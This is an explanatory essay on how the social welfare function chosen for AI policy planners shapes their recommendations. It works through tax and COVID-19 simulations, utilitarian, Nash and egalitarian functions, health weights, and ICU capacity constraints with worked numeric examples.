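# Choosing the social welfare function for AI policy design: which priorities count and who sets them

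## What an AI planner optimises and what a social welfare function is

An AI planner is a learning system that searches, usually inside a simulation, for the public policy that scores highest on a given objective. The objective is normally a social welfare function: a rule that turns a policy's outcomes for everyone affected into one score, so that policies can be ranked. Economists have worked with such functions since the 1930s. Computer scientists began training planners on them around 2020, and have since applied the method to problems including income tax and pandemic restrictions. The function is the planner's only standard for what makes a society better off, so whoever writes it settles much of the recommendation before the search begins.

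Two fields use the word "policy" differently. A government's policy is a measure, such as a tax schedule or an order to close restaurants. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, a policy is a learned decision rule that determines what the system does next, given what it observes. Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) trained a planner on a simulation of US COVID-19 measures. Their paper, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, reserves "policy" for the government's measures and uses "behavioral policy" for the rules that the simulated actors follow. An AI planner involves both senses, because it learns a decision rule whose output is a public policy.

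### Learning on two levels

If a government raises the income tax rate on high earnings, some people may work fewer hours or delay a bonus until next year, and the extra revenue may fall short of the forecast. A planner that assumed people wouldn't change their behaviour would choose badly. Past data are of limited help because they record how people behaved under the old rates. Two-level reinforcement learning tries to address this by training the planner while the actors it governs also learn and adapt to its policy.

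*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021) trains an AI planner to set income tax. In the main simulation, four or ten artificial workers move around a small map, gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for coins. A run lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a rate for every income bracket. The workers then choose what to do and how much, and the simulation collects the tax and pays it back in equal shares. A worker's reward rises with its money after tax and falls with its labour, while the planner's reward is the gain in social welfare. Over many runs, the workers and the planner shift their decision rules towards whatever earned more reward.

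The workers learned to avoid tax, though nobody had programmed them to. High earners bunched their work into certain years so that more of their income fell into low-rate brackets, and they often paid less than they would have on a steady income. A planner that optimises against such workers has to find rates that still do well when workers avoid tax in this way.

The method is hard because the planner and the workers must each adapt to changes in the other's behaviour. When the planner changes the tax rates, the best way to work changes too, and while the workers are still adjusting, their behaviour gives the planner misleading evidence about its rates. Zheng and colleagues therefore staggered the training. Workers first practised under highly random taxes, with the costs of labour and tax phased in gradually, before the planner started to optimise in earnest.

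The same difficulty appears in newer systems. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to propose tax schedules and up to a hundred others to play workers with short biographies. The planner reached about 65% of the best attainable welfare with a tax year of 16 steps and 90% with a tax year of 128, but the short-year runs also had fewer steps in total, so the length of the year may not explain the whole difference. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), later tax research went from a handful of workers to ten thousand simulated households, which also learned to avoid tax.

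### From many outcomes to one score

Welfare economists usually write a social welfare function as

W(U₁(x), U₂(x), …, Uₙ(x)).

Here x is a state of society, such as the country after a tax reform. Uᵢ(x) is how well person i fares in that state, and W combines the n numbers into one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* calls this the "Bergson-Samuelson" function, after the economists Abram Bergson and Paul Samuelson.

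*Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for engineers who automate the sharing of scarce resources, sets out a theorem on when a ranking of whole societies can be reduced to a single formula of this kind. The ranking must be complete and consistent, and it must meet three conditions. If everyone is better off in one outcome than in another, the better one must rank higher. The order of two outcomes may depend only on how people fare in those two. And the ranking must be continuous, so that tiny errors in measuring wellbeing do not overturn it. If there are at least three possible outcomes, any such ranking matches some continuous function of the individual numbers.

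The theorem does not specify the shape of W, and it assumes that the wellbeing numbers already exist. Before anyone can add or compare one person's 10 and another's 2, someone must put both people's wellbeing on a common scale.

In work on AI planners, the function comes in two usual forms. One is a weighted sum of indices, each of which measures a single dimension for the whole population. Trott and colleagues used

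F = αH + (1 − α)E,

where H is a health index, E an economic index and α the health weight, a number from 0 to 1. Take two invented policies. A strict one scores 0.8 on health and 0.4 on the economy, and a loose one scores 0.5 and 0.8. At α = 0.5 the loose policy wins, by 0.65 to 0.60. At α = 0.7 the strict one wins, by 0.68 to 0.59. The switch comes at a weight of about 0.57, and nothing about the policies themselves has changed.

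The other form works person by person, first scoring how well each individual fares across all dimensions and then combining those scores. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy helps show how the two forms can disagree. In one society, Ann has 1 unit of health and 1 of income, and Bob has 2 of each. In another, Ann has 1 of health and 2 of income, and Bob has the reverse. Average health and average income are both 1.5 in each society, so a weighted sum of those averages gives both societies the same score whatever α is. But in the first society, Ann is worse off than Bob in both dimensions. A person-by-person function can score that society lower if it gives some priority to the worse off.

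Trott and colleagues used indices mostly because their data were limited. They had figures for deaths and unemployment by state, but little on how the same measures affected different social groups, and their simulation treats everyone as affected alike. A function based on individual welfare adds little when the simulation records no differences between people.

### Utilitarian, Nash and egalitarian functions

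Three person-by-person functions come up again and again. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, list them as candidate objectives for an AI policy-maker. With u₁ to uₙ standing for the wellbeing of n people, and with the utilitarian function written as a mean (for a fixed population the sum gives the same ranking), they are:

- Utilitarian: (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n
- Nash: (u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ)^(1/n)
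- Egalitarian: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The utilitarian function gives a unit of wellbeing the same weight whoever receives it. The Nash function weighs gains proportionally, so raising one person's wellbeing from 2 to 4 increases the score exactly as much as raising another's from 10 to 20. The egalitarian function depends only on the wellbeing of the worst-off person.

All three belong to one family, the generalized p-mean:

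Wₚ = ((u₁ᵖ + u₂ᵖ + … + uₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p).

Setting p = 1 gives the utilitarian mean. The formula would divide by zero at p = 0, but it approaches the Nash function as p approaches 0. As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the egalitarian minimum. The lower p is, the more the worst-off count. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) define the family for strictly positive numbers in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* and note that it is the only class of functions that satisfies a short list of standard conditions. One of these is symmetry, which means that swapping two people's positions does not change the score.

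Now suppose that policy X leaves two people with wellbeing of 10 and 2, while policy Y leaves both with 5.

| Function | p | Policy X (10 and 2) | Policy Y (5 and 5) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 1 | 6 | 5 | X |
| Nash | 0 | 4.47 | 5 | Y |
| p-mean with p = −1 | −1 | 3.33 | 5 | Y |
| Egalitarian | −∞ | 2 | 5 | Y |

X produces more total wellbeing, 12 against 10, so a utilitarian prefers it. The other functions favour Y because the second person does much better under it. The preferred policy changes at a p of roughly 0.35. At p = 0.4 policy X scores 5.08 and wins, while at p = 0.3 it scores 4.92 and loses. Kim and colleagues warn that small changes in p can sometimes produce dramatically different policies, and this happens even in this toy case. It is hard to imagine anyone, expert or not, being firmly convinced that p should be 0.4 rather than 0.3.

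Each function has a drawback. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) gives the standard objection to the utilitarian sum, which is that a world where half the people have a wellbeing of 1 and half have 0 scores the same as one where everyone has 0.5. The Nash and egalitarian functions avoid this problem, but either score falls to 0 if a single person is at 0, however well everyone else is doing. This makes both scores sensitive to noise in the data on individuals.

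The choice also depends on what the numbers measure. If they were incomes (10 and 2 under X, 5 and 5 under Y) and wellbeing grew with the logarithm of income, a utilitarian would choose Y as well, because the natural logarithms add up to 3.00 under X and 3.22 under Y. The utilitarian would then prefer equal incomes because extra income adds less to a richer person's wellbeing, not because of any objection to unequal wellbeing.

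Electricity grid operators already face a version of this choice. When rooftop solar panels produce more power than the local lines can carry, the operator has to refuse some of it. Hall and colleagues compare three rules for deciding whose power to refuse. The operator can refuse as little power as possible in total, which suits a law that promotes renewable energy but may impose large cuts on a few households. It can make the largest individual cut as small as possible, which spreads the cuts evenly and fits a duty of equal access. Or it can maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power it accepts from each household, which amounts to the Nash function and never refuses all of a household's power. Each rule serves a respectable public aim, but the amount accepted from each household depends on which rule the operator uses.

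The tax simulations show that the effect of choosing one social welfare function over another depends on the economy, so it can't be predicted from the formula alone. Zheng and colleagues used two objectives, one of which multiplies equality by productivity. They call the other utilitarian, though it weights each worker's wellbeing by the inverse of their pre-tax income, which already favours the poor. Karten and colleagues use the same weights. On the utilitarian objective, tax rates from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez always scored higher than a stylised version of the US federal schedule. On equality times productivity, the federal schedule often scored higher, especially with ten workers. The AI planner's own schedules were similar under both objectives with four workers but diverged with ten.

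### The question as it stood in 2021

Trott and colleagues acknowledged that their function was narrow. It captured a basic trade-off between public health and the economy, but they noted that welfare could also include keeping intensive-care (ICU) beds available, preventing businesses from failing and minimising inequality. They wrote that real use would require careful thought about the definition and "input from a sufficient set of representative stakeholders" (people or groups affected by a policy or responsible for it). They did not say which stakeholders would be sufficient, or what should happen when stakeholders disagree. They presented the work as descriptive and as a proof of concept, and did not endorse using its policies.

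That passage raises the question of which outcomes enter the function, with what weights, and how much extra the worst-off should count. It also raises the question of who gets to decide. These questions are separate, since a panel of economists and a referendum could both arrive at the egalitarian function, or both reject it, but they are hard to keep apart in practice. In *Deep mechanism design*, a review of AI-designed social and economic rules, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers who train a system on people's preferences must decide which groups to sample and which social welfare function will combine the answers. Letting the public choose therefore leaves a smaller version of the original problem.

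Engineers often write the social welfare function. Hall and colleagues observe that control engineers increasingly have to make assumptions about what society wants, and that they mostly follow industry habit when they do.

There are three main views on who should choose the social welfare function. The first is that experts should derive it from ethical principles. This approach can produce prioritarian functions, which value a benefit more the worse off its recipient is. The second leaves the choice to those who govern, since they answer for the consequences and their past decisions already imply a set of weights. The third is that the affected public should set the priorities, as in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, where people vote on the objective that the planner then optimises. Sceptics doubt that any of these approaches is adequate. Tacchetti and colleagues concede that training a system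 on votes or numerical rewards gives only a limited version of democracy, one that leaves out deliberation, institutions and representative leadership.

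## How the weight on health changed the policies learned for COVID-19

Arguing about who should write the social welfare function is worthwhile only if the function substantially changes what a planner recommends. The 2021 pandemic simulation by Trott and colleagues shows most clearly that it does. They trained policies on the same simulated epidemic many times, varying the weight on health relative to the economy, and looked at what the simulated governments did.

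### Fifty-one states and one federal planner

The simulation has two levels of government, the states and a federal planner. Each of the 51 US states (counting Washington, D.C.) picks a stringency level from 1 (everything open) to 10 (the tightest closures). The scale comes from the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, a database that combines measures such as limits on indoor dining into a single number. The planner sets a direct payment to residents, in 20 steps from $0 to about $55 per person per day. The top rate is roughly $20,000 a year, or nearly 30% of what the simulated economy normally produces per person. To prevent rapid policy changes, Trott and colleagues let a state change its stringency at most once every 28 days and let the planner change the payment every 90 days.

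The infection model divides each state's population into susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated people. The transmission rate falls linearly as stringency rises, after a delay of 29 days (the delay at which the two were most strongly correlated in the data). Each day, one in 14 infected people recovers or dies, and 2% of these people die. Vaccination starts in mid-January 2021 and gives complete immunity.

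In the model, unemployment rises when a state tightens its rules and falls when it loosens them, and the effect of each change fades with time. Daily output is about $321 for each person working, plus any federal payment. The dead and a tenth of the infected drop out of the workforce, so an uncontrolled epidemic does a little economic damage even without restrictions.

Each actor has its own version of the objective F = αH + (1 − α)E. The health index H falls with each COVID-19 death in the actor's territory. The economic index E rises with output, but each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If x is output as a share of its pre-pandemic level, E is 2 − 1/x before rescaling. Losing a tenth of normal output lowers this value by 0.11 if output was at its normal level, but by 0.18 if output had already dropped to 80% of normal. The federal index uses national output minus the cost of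 borrowing the money for the payments. A payment therefore raises a state's economic index and lowers the federal one.

Trott and colleagues staggered the training as in the tax simulations, starting with near-random federal payments, and kept the decision rules simple enough to read. The states' rule tightened restrictions as infections rose and loosened them as people recovered or got vaccinated. It also loosened them just because time had passed, and Trott and colleagues suggest that a practitioner might want to remove this effect of time.

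### Results with the default weights

To compare the learned policies with the real ones, Trott and colleagues inferred a default weight on health for each government from what it had done in 2020. With these weights, the learned policies were stricter than the real ones at the start of the outbreak, in March 2020, and then relaxed faster. Through the end of April 2021, they led to considerably fewer simulated deaths than the real policies, but higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7% higher, and welfare also rose in 33 of the 51 states.

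The states did less well than the federal government because the planner paid out far less money than was actually spent. Actual federal payments in the period came to $630 billion, or nearly $5 per person per day, while the planner paid out $35 billion on average, or about 26 cents per person per day. The states benefit from payments, but the cost is counted only in the federal index, so smaller payments make the states worse off on their own measure. For 18 states, the better balance of deaths and jobs did not make up for this loss.

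### Results when the federal government put more weight on health

To vary the priorities, Trott and colleagues used a health multiplier, m. It multiplies the ratio α/(1 − α), which is the weight on health divided by the weight on the economy. Suppose that an actor's default α is 0.40. The ratio is 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. With m = 4 it becomes 2.67, and the new weight is 2.67/3.67, or about 0.73. In general,

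new α = mα / (1 − α + mα).

So a multiplier of 4 raises an actor's weight from 0.80 to only 0.94. It doesn't quadruple the weight itself, which can't exceed 1.

When the federal multiplier was 4 and the states kept their default weights, average payments rose to $4.4 trillion, or about $33 per person per day. This was seven times the real total and more than 100 times what the planner had paid at the default weights. The states also became stricter, although their own priorities hadn't changed.

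This happens because the economic index is concave, so a given loss of output lowers it less when output is higher. Suppose a state's output has fallen to 80% of normal, and it could save some lives with a closure that would lower output by another 10 points. Without federal money, the closure lowers the state's economic index by 0.18. With a federal payment worth 20% of normal output, the same closure takes the state from 100% to 90% and lowers the index by only 0.11, almost 40% less, while saving the same number of lives. A state that would have stayed open without the payment may therefore choose to close.

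The federal planner can't order closures itself. It can reduce deaths only by using borrowed money to make closure cheaper for the states. This was hardly ever worthwhile at the default weights, but at m = 4 it was worth spending trillions.

Raising the federal multiplier tended to improve both the states' health and economic indices, because the cost of the payments appears only in the federal accounts. Someone who looked only at the states' scores could easily conclude that giving more priority to health costs nothing.

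Raising the states' own multipliers had a more predictable effect. As the multipliers rose, the states accepted larger losses on the economic index to gain on the health index. A change in priorities can therefore lead to larger payments or directly to tighter closures, depending on whose welfare function changes.

### Why a weight of 0.5 is not equal concern

The weight α applies to the health index H and the economic index E, so its meaning depends on how they are scaled. Trott and colleagues set H to 0 and E to 1 for a policy of full opening, and H to 1 and E to 0 for full closure. One unit of H is therefore the entire health gain from full closure in a given territory, and one unit of E is the entire economic loss. Setting α to 0.5 treats that gain and that loss as equal in value, whatever their sizes, which is not necessarily the same as caring equally about health and the economy.

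Suppose that full closure would save 20,000 lives and cost $100 billion. Equal weights then imply that a life is worth $5 million. If closure would save only 2,000 lives at the same cost, equal weights imply $50 million. Nobody decided that lives should count ten times as much in the second case. Ignoring the curve in the economic index, the implied value of a life is

α/(1 − α) × (cost of full closure / lives saved by full closure).

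| Health weight α | Closure saves 20,000 lives | Closure saves 2,000 lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | $3.3 million per life | $33 million per life |
| 0.50 | $5 million per life | $50 million per life |
| 0.73 (0.40 with m = 4) | $13.3 million per life | $133 million per life |

Awkwardly, the more lives closure can save, the lower the implied value of each one. That value also changes whenever the model is re-estimated. If the estimate of deaths prevented by closure doubled, the value of a life would halve while α stayed the same. Because each state has its own two extremes, 51 states with identical weights could have 51 different values for a life.

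The multiplier is easier to interpret because setting m to 4 quadruples the implied value of a life, whatever the starting value. The scaling therefore does little harm to the comparisons in the 2021 study, which inferred the default weights on the same scales and then changed them by a multiplier. But when a minister, an expert panel or a voter has to state α directly, choosing 0.6 means little unless they also know what full closure would save and what it would cost.

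One alternative is to put everything in dollars from the start, as Irons and Raftery (2025) did in *Optimal pandemic control strategies and cost-effectiveness of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical interventions* for the measures that US states took in 2020. They estimated how much each of 11 kinds of measure reduced transmission, assigned a dollar cost to infections and restrictions, and searched for the schedule with the lowest total cost. The best policies used masks, testing, contact tracing, distancing orders and workplace closures when infections rose, but never closed schools. They estimated that such a schedule would have cut that year's total cost from $4.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion and very probably prevented more than 100,000 deaths.

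The result on schools depends heavily on how lost learning is counted. Irons and Raftery put it at $2 trillion or more in future output, whereas many earlier studies had counted only the lost work of school staff and parents. The economic index in the 2021 simulation leaves out that loss because it measures current output. Its planner couldn't have acted on the loss either, since a single stringency number doesn't allow a state to close offices and keep schools open. So what goes into the economic index can matter as much as the weight on it. Working in dollars makes the exchange rate between health and the economy explicit, but someone still has to choose the dollar value of a death.

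### How far to trust the simulation

The model of unemployment fits the data better than the model of deaths. In the 2020 data used for calibration, the simulation explained 80% of the variance in unemployment across states and time, but only 39% of the variance in deaths. For the first months of 2021, which were not used for calibration, the figures were 54% and 35%. Trott and colleagues describe the fit as good, and the simulated national totals follow the real ones fairly closely. But the health index consists entirely of deaths, so the effect of the health weight depends on the less accurate part of the model.

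A robustness test varied how strongly unemployment responds to restrictions by up to 50% in either direction, and how strongly transmission responds by up to 15%. The learned policies still beat the real ones in most of these cases. That is reassuring about the 4.7% figure, although 15% looks like a narrow range for a model that leaves about 60% of the variance in deaths unexplained. The test also doesn't establish whether the jump from $35 billion to $4.4 trillion would survive. The direction of that jump follows from the incentives built into the model, but its size depends on how strongly state governments respond to federal money, which Trott and colleagues assumed through the shape of the economic index and did not estimate from data.

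Other simplifications also affect the results. Infections never cross state lines, so a strict state keeps the full benefit of its own closure. A given stringency level always has the same effect on transmission, however tired of restrictions people have become. The simulation treats everyone alike, so a waiter runs the same risks as a programmer who works from home. The learned policies start in March 2020, but Trott and colleagues trained them in a simulation fitted to the whole of that year, which gave the planner information that no government had at the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* similarly warns that the ranking of tax schedules in the tax version of the AI Economist holds only if people cannot respond in ways the model leaves out.

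Percentage gains in welfare can't be compared across health weights, because each weight defines a different measure of welfare. The 4.7% gain at the default weights and the gain at m = 4 therefore don't show which planner did more good. Suppose that the real policy scores 0.60 on both indices and a learned policy scores 0.70 on health and 0.55 on the economy. At α = 0.40 the learned policy improves welfare by 1.7%. At α = 0.73 the same policy, with the same deaths and unemployment, improves it by 9.8%. Policies learned under different weights can still be compared on deaths, jobs and dollars.

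### Planners since 2021

Most later epidemic planners also trade health against the economy. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, reviewed 13 journal studies and found this trade-off in 11. The other two rewarded only suppressing infections. The reviewers criticise the field for simplifying economic costs and for doing little to test whether the learned policies are robust.

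These models often use a rough proxy for economic harm. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (2026), another review, describes a planner that uses retail sales to represent the economy. Many others subtract points for strict measures. In *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, the penalty for a full lockdown is 15 times the penalty for limited social distancing, although some studies of COVID-19 measures suggest a factor of 5 or 6. The larger number was chosen to make the contrast between the two measures clearer. That is reasonable in a study of algorithms but would be a poor basis for a real lockdown decision.

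Two studies from 2025 varied the priorities directly. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) simulated intensive care in England over 300 days from August 2020. Every ten days, a planner chose one of four levels of restriction. It lost one point a day for each occupied intensive-care bed, plus a penalty for restrictions that was multiplied by a socio-economic weight of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.2, it imposed strict measures and greatly reduced the load on intensive care. At the higher weights, it tended to avoid strict measures, and there were more patients in intensive care, though still fewer than under England's actual policy.

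These weights are no easier to interpret than α. In the planner's cost formula, a day of full lockdown adds 800 points times the number of days it has lasted, so the tenth day adds 8,000 points before weighting. At a weight of 0.2 that equals 1,600 occupied beds, and at 0.8 it equals 6,400. Iannucci and colleagues present the formula as illustrative and invite policymakers to change it. Making the lockdown term grow more slowly would have much the same effect as lowering the weight.

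In *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL*, Chen and Zilka (2025) gave one planner three priorities in a simulated 50-day outbreak on the scale of the UK. The planner could set closures, quarantine and vaccination, each from 0 to 10. When it had to balance infections against economic disruption, it kept all three below 3. When its priority was reducing infections, it intervened strongly and early, then eased off. When its priority was protecting the economy, it did nothing, and infections and deaths reached several times their levels under the other two priorities.

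The last result follows almost directly from how the economic cost is defined. That cost includes closures and quarantine but not the damage done by illness, so doing nothing is always the cheapest option. Chen and Zilka say that they did not calibrate it to real figures and use it mainly to compare strategies. The formula also assigns no cost to vaccination, yet the balanced policy kept vaccination low too. With any weight on reducing infections, the best policy should vaccinate as much as possible, which suggests that the learned policy wasn't the best one for its stated priorities.

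A difference between two learned policies may come partly from the learning process. In *Optimization of Infectious Disease Intervention Measures Based on Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained two algorithms on the same simulation of the UK epidemic. Both held cumulative infections to about 320,000, but one began with an emergency lockdown and then kept restrictions light, while the other repeatedly moved between levels of restriction. The researchers left a closer study of the reward function to future work. Trott and colleagues reduced the effect of the learning process by averaging over ten training runs with different random starting points.

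A planner can also be trained without fixing a weight first. *Exploring the Pareto front of multi-objective COVID-19 mitigation policies using reinforcement learning* (2022) does this for the end of Belgium's first lockdown. Its planner learns an approximation of the Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another. The two objectives are COVID-19 cases, including hospitalisations, and the social burden of the restrictions. A government could then choose a policy by its predicted outcomes, which is probably easier than choosing an abstract number such as 0.6. It would still have to decide which trade-off to accept, and it could only choose among outcomes that the model measures.

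None of these studies has a second level of government with its own objective, so none of them tests the finding about federal payments.

Some of the newest planners have no explicit weight on the economy. In *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) assigned a language model to each of several US states and prompted it to limit the spread of disease. In the main experiments, the models could change when people traveled between states but not how many traveled in total. Fixing the total protects some economic activity, but nobody can specify how much that activity is worth.

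Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *EpiWorld*, also use a language model to propose measures, and score the results on hospitalisations alone. Their best version reduced simulated hospitalisations by 59% compared with historical policy during the Omicron wave. Public-health rules limit what the model should propose, partly by requiring measures to be proportionate, and in 2,640 decisions based on US data they never allowed a full stay-at-home order. The rules therefore contain a judgement about how much restriction a given health benefit can justify, but don't express it as an adjustable weight. Memon and colleagues acknowledge that real deployment would face economic and political constraints missing from their system's goals.

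## What happens when hospital capacity, business survival or inequality is added

The 2021 simulation scored policies only on deaths and output, although Trott and colleagues suggested that the function might also include hospital capacity, business failures and inequality. Adding any of these requires choosing its mathematical form as well as its weight, and the form alone can change which policy is recommended.

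Policies A, B and C are invented examples of a loose, a moderate and a strict response to an epidemic. Peak ICU use is the largest number of intensive-care patients at any one time, as a share of the beds available.

| Policy | Health | Economy | Peak ICU use | Income index of the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 180% | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 110% | 0.3 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.3 | 70% | 0.2 |

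With equal weights on health and the economy, A scores 0.55, B 0.65 and C 0.60, so the planner picks B.

### Weights, penalties and hard constraints

The simplest way to add a priority is to give it a share of the score. Suppose that health and the economy get 0.4 each and the income of the poorest fifth gets 0.2. A now scores 0.60, B 0.58 and C 0.52, so the planner picks A despite its very low health score. If health and the economy split the remaining weight equally, the planner switches to A once the new term's weight passes one sixth. With a weighted term, a large enough gain on one measure can make up for any loss on another, at a fixed exchange rate.

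A constant weight in the welfare function is poorly suited to ICU use. With one, lowering peak use from 70% to 60% of capacity would raise the score as much as lowering it from 110% to 100%, even though every patient already had a bed at 70%.

A penalty avoids this because it applies only above capacity. With health and the economy weighted equally again, the penalty subtracts k times the excess over capacity from each score, where k is the penalty rate. The excess is 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B and zero for C, so A scores 0.55 − 0.8k, B scores 0.65 − 0.1k and C stays at 0.60. B scores highest when k is below 0.5, and C does when k is above 0.5. The planner will still accept some overcrowding if the gain elsewhere is big enough.

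A hard constraint is a limit that a policy may not break, whatever the gains elsewhere. A cap at 100% of ICU capacity rules out A and B before the planner compares scores, leaving only C. In *Optimal interventions in networks during a pandemic*, the planner has a strict threshold for new infections and is willing to pay "an infinitely high economic price" to stay under it. A cap does not distinguish between outcomes below the limit, so it treats a peak of 99% the same as a peak of 20%.

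Hard constraints can also conflict. In a VoxEU column on COVID-19, Baldwin described a corridor for containment policy. Hospital capacity sets the minimum strictness that is medically acceptable, and public tolerance, which hunger or outrageous inequality could quickly exhaust, sets the maximum. If the minimum is above the maximum, no policy satisfies both. The same would happen in the example if it had a floor of 0.25 on the income index of the poorest fifth as well as the ICU cap, because the floor would rule out C and the cap would rule out A and B. Someone would then have to relax one of the limits and so make the trade-off they were supposed to avoid.

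### Planning around intensive-care beds

Limits based on hospital capacity were popular with modellers and officials in 2020, and *Road to recovery* (Loertscher and Muir, 2021) explains much of their appeal. Its planner maximises economic output while keeping the number of patients needing treatment within hospital capacity. The problem doesn't include the value of a life, so policymakers can "avoid explicitly trading off dollars against lives". A Dutch exercise that asked citizens which restrictions to lift gave them a similar limit on healthcare pressure.

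California adopted a rule of this kind in December 2020. According to *California Health Officials Announce a Regional Stay at Home Order* (Office of the Governor of California, 2020), the state would close bars, hair salons, museums and cinemas in any region with less than 15% of its ICU capacity available. Restaurants could sell only takeaway food, and shops could fill to 20% of capacity. Schools that were already open could stay open. The order would last at least three weeks and end only when projections four weeks ahead showed at least 15% of ICU capacity free. San Joaquin Valley and Southern California fell below the threshold within two days, according to *State Officials Announce Latest COVID-19 Facts* (California Department of Public Health, 2020).

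Both regions later reached 0.0%, according to Planetizen's *California's Hospital Crisis* (2020). Hospitals then went into surge mode, which adds about 20% to their usual capacity. The 15% figure was therefore a trigger for state action rather than a hard constraint in the sense used above. Acting at 15% couldn't guarantee that hospitals would stay within capacity, because people infected before the closures kept arriving for weeks. Loertscher and Muir warn that a policy based only on current data will break the capacity limit. California used current data to decide when to impose its order and forecasts to decide when to lift it.

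*Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) describes the four-stage system that guided Austin, Texas, from May 2020. The stage depended on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions. The researchers ran 300 simulated epidemics and searched for the admission thresholds that gave at least a 95% chance of staying within ICU capacity at the lowest social cost. The resulting thresholds for tightening restrictions were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

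In the same simulated city, the optimised thresholds led to a median of 14 days in the strictest stage and a 2.7% chance of running out of ICU beds. Reopening criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute almost eliminated that risk but required 42 days. Thresholds based on France's alert system did worse than the optimised ones on both measures, with 39 days and a 38% chance. Badly chosen thresholds can therefore be worse for both lives and livelihoods, however the two are weighted.

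In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity for COVID-19 patients from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other conditions and too few staff. The researchers then lowered the thresholds for the two strictest stages. The city entered the strictest stage on 23 December, and ICU use peaked just below 200 on 12 January 2021. If the planners had kept the old figure, the same system would presumably have tightened restrictions too late.

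### What a cap leaves out

Miclo, Spiro and Weibull (2020), in *Optimal epidemic suppression under an ICU constraint*, solved for the cheapest policy for a planner whose only limit on infections is hospital capacity. The planner does nothing until infections reach the limit, then imposes harsh restrictions at once and relaxes them gradually while infections stay exactly at the limit. Miclo and colleagues call this "filling the box".

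The reason is visible in the equation for the epidemic. Let x be the share of people still susceptible, y the share infected, b the transmission rate and r the rate at which infected people recover or die. The infected share changes at the rate

bxy − ry,

so it holds steady when b = r/x. As more people catch the disease and recover, x falls and the planner can allow a higher b. Keeping infections any lower would cost money and leave ventilators idle, which this planner regards as waste. The model treats deaths that happen despite the best care as outside the planner's control.

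Those deaths can be numerous. In a pilot for the Austin system, *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) minimised days of lockdown subject to a limit on hospital beds, and compared the result with two extremes, projected to September 2021.

| Plan | Days of lockdown | Expected deaths counted by the model | Hospital capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
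| Continuous lockdown | 555 | 81 | Not exceeded |
| Lockdown triggered by admissions | 135 | 2,929 | Not exceeded |
| No lockdown after 1 May 2020 | 38 | 2,957 | Exceeded by 80% |

Duque and colleagues say that the triggered plan is not designed to minimise deaths. In the table, it requires 97 more days of lockdown than the plan with no further lockdowns, yet prevents only 28 of the deaths the model counts. Its real benefit is that about 23,000 more patients get critical care, but the model doesn't count deaths from lack of that care. Scoring the plans only on counted deaths and days of lockdown would therefore give a planner almost no reason to protect the hospitals.

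How much a coming vaccine changes the best policy also depends on the welfare function. In the model by Loertscher and Muir, the prospect of a vaccine barely changes the best policy until the vaccine arrives. *Health versus Wealth* (Glover, Heathcote and colleagues, 2023) includes the value of being alive in the welfare function. Its planner shuts the whole nonessential sector when vaccines are about to arrive in early 2021, but only about half as much when no vaccine is expected. Delaying an infection until after the person is vaccinated may save a life, but that delay has no value to a planner that cares only about staying under the hospital capacity cap.

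### The price implied by a limit

Many economists reply that a limit still puts a value on a life but leaves that value unstated. Imperial College London's *The costs of lockdown could far outweigh the benefits* reports the view of the economist David Miles, who assessed lockdown using quality-adjusted life years, the measure British health officials use for treatments. On this view, nobody can judge whether a restriction is worth its cost without a measure of this kind. *Health economics and emergence from COVID-19 lockdown* adds that politicians naturally dislike admitting that trade-offs exist but make them anyway.

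The three policies show how to find the price. Raising the cap from 100% to 110% would let the planner choose B, which scores 0.65 against C's 0.60. Keeping the cap therefore costs 0.05 of welfare to avoid an excess of 0.1, so the government acts as if the penalty rate were at least 0.5. Economists call the gain from slightly loosening a constraint its shadow price. (A Lagrange multiplier, the usual mathematical tool for finding it, appears in the proof by Loertscher and Muir, who also plot how much output rises as the capacity limit does.)

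The implied penalty rate depends on circumstances unrelated to anyone's values. If C's economic index were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the cap would still leave only C, but C would score 0.50 and the implied rate would be at least 1.5, three times as high as before. When hospitals have plenty of room, the implied rate is zero. A fixed limit applied across many regions therefore implies many different values for the same protection, much as a fixed α did across the states.

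We can do a similar calculation for real plans. Choosing Austin's triggered plan over continuous lockdown would mean accepting about 2,850 more deaths to avoid 420 days of lockdown, or nearly seven deaths for each day avoided. But Duque and colleagues assumed that a continuous lockdown was unattainable, so this ratio doesn't show how much officials in Austin thought a life was worth. For the UK, *Estimating the monetary value of the deaths prevented* (2020) valued the switch to suppressing the virus at about £100 billion, or 5% of GDP, if the people saved would have lived another eight years on average.

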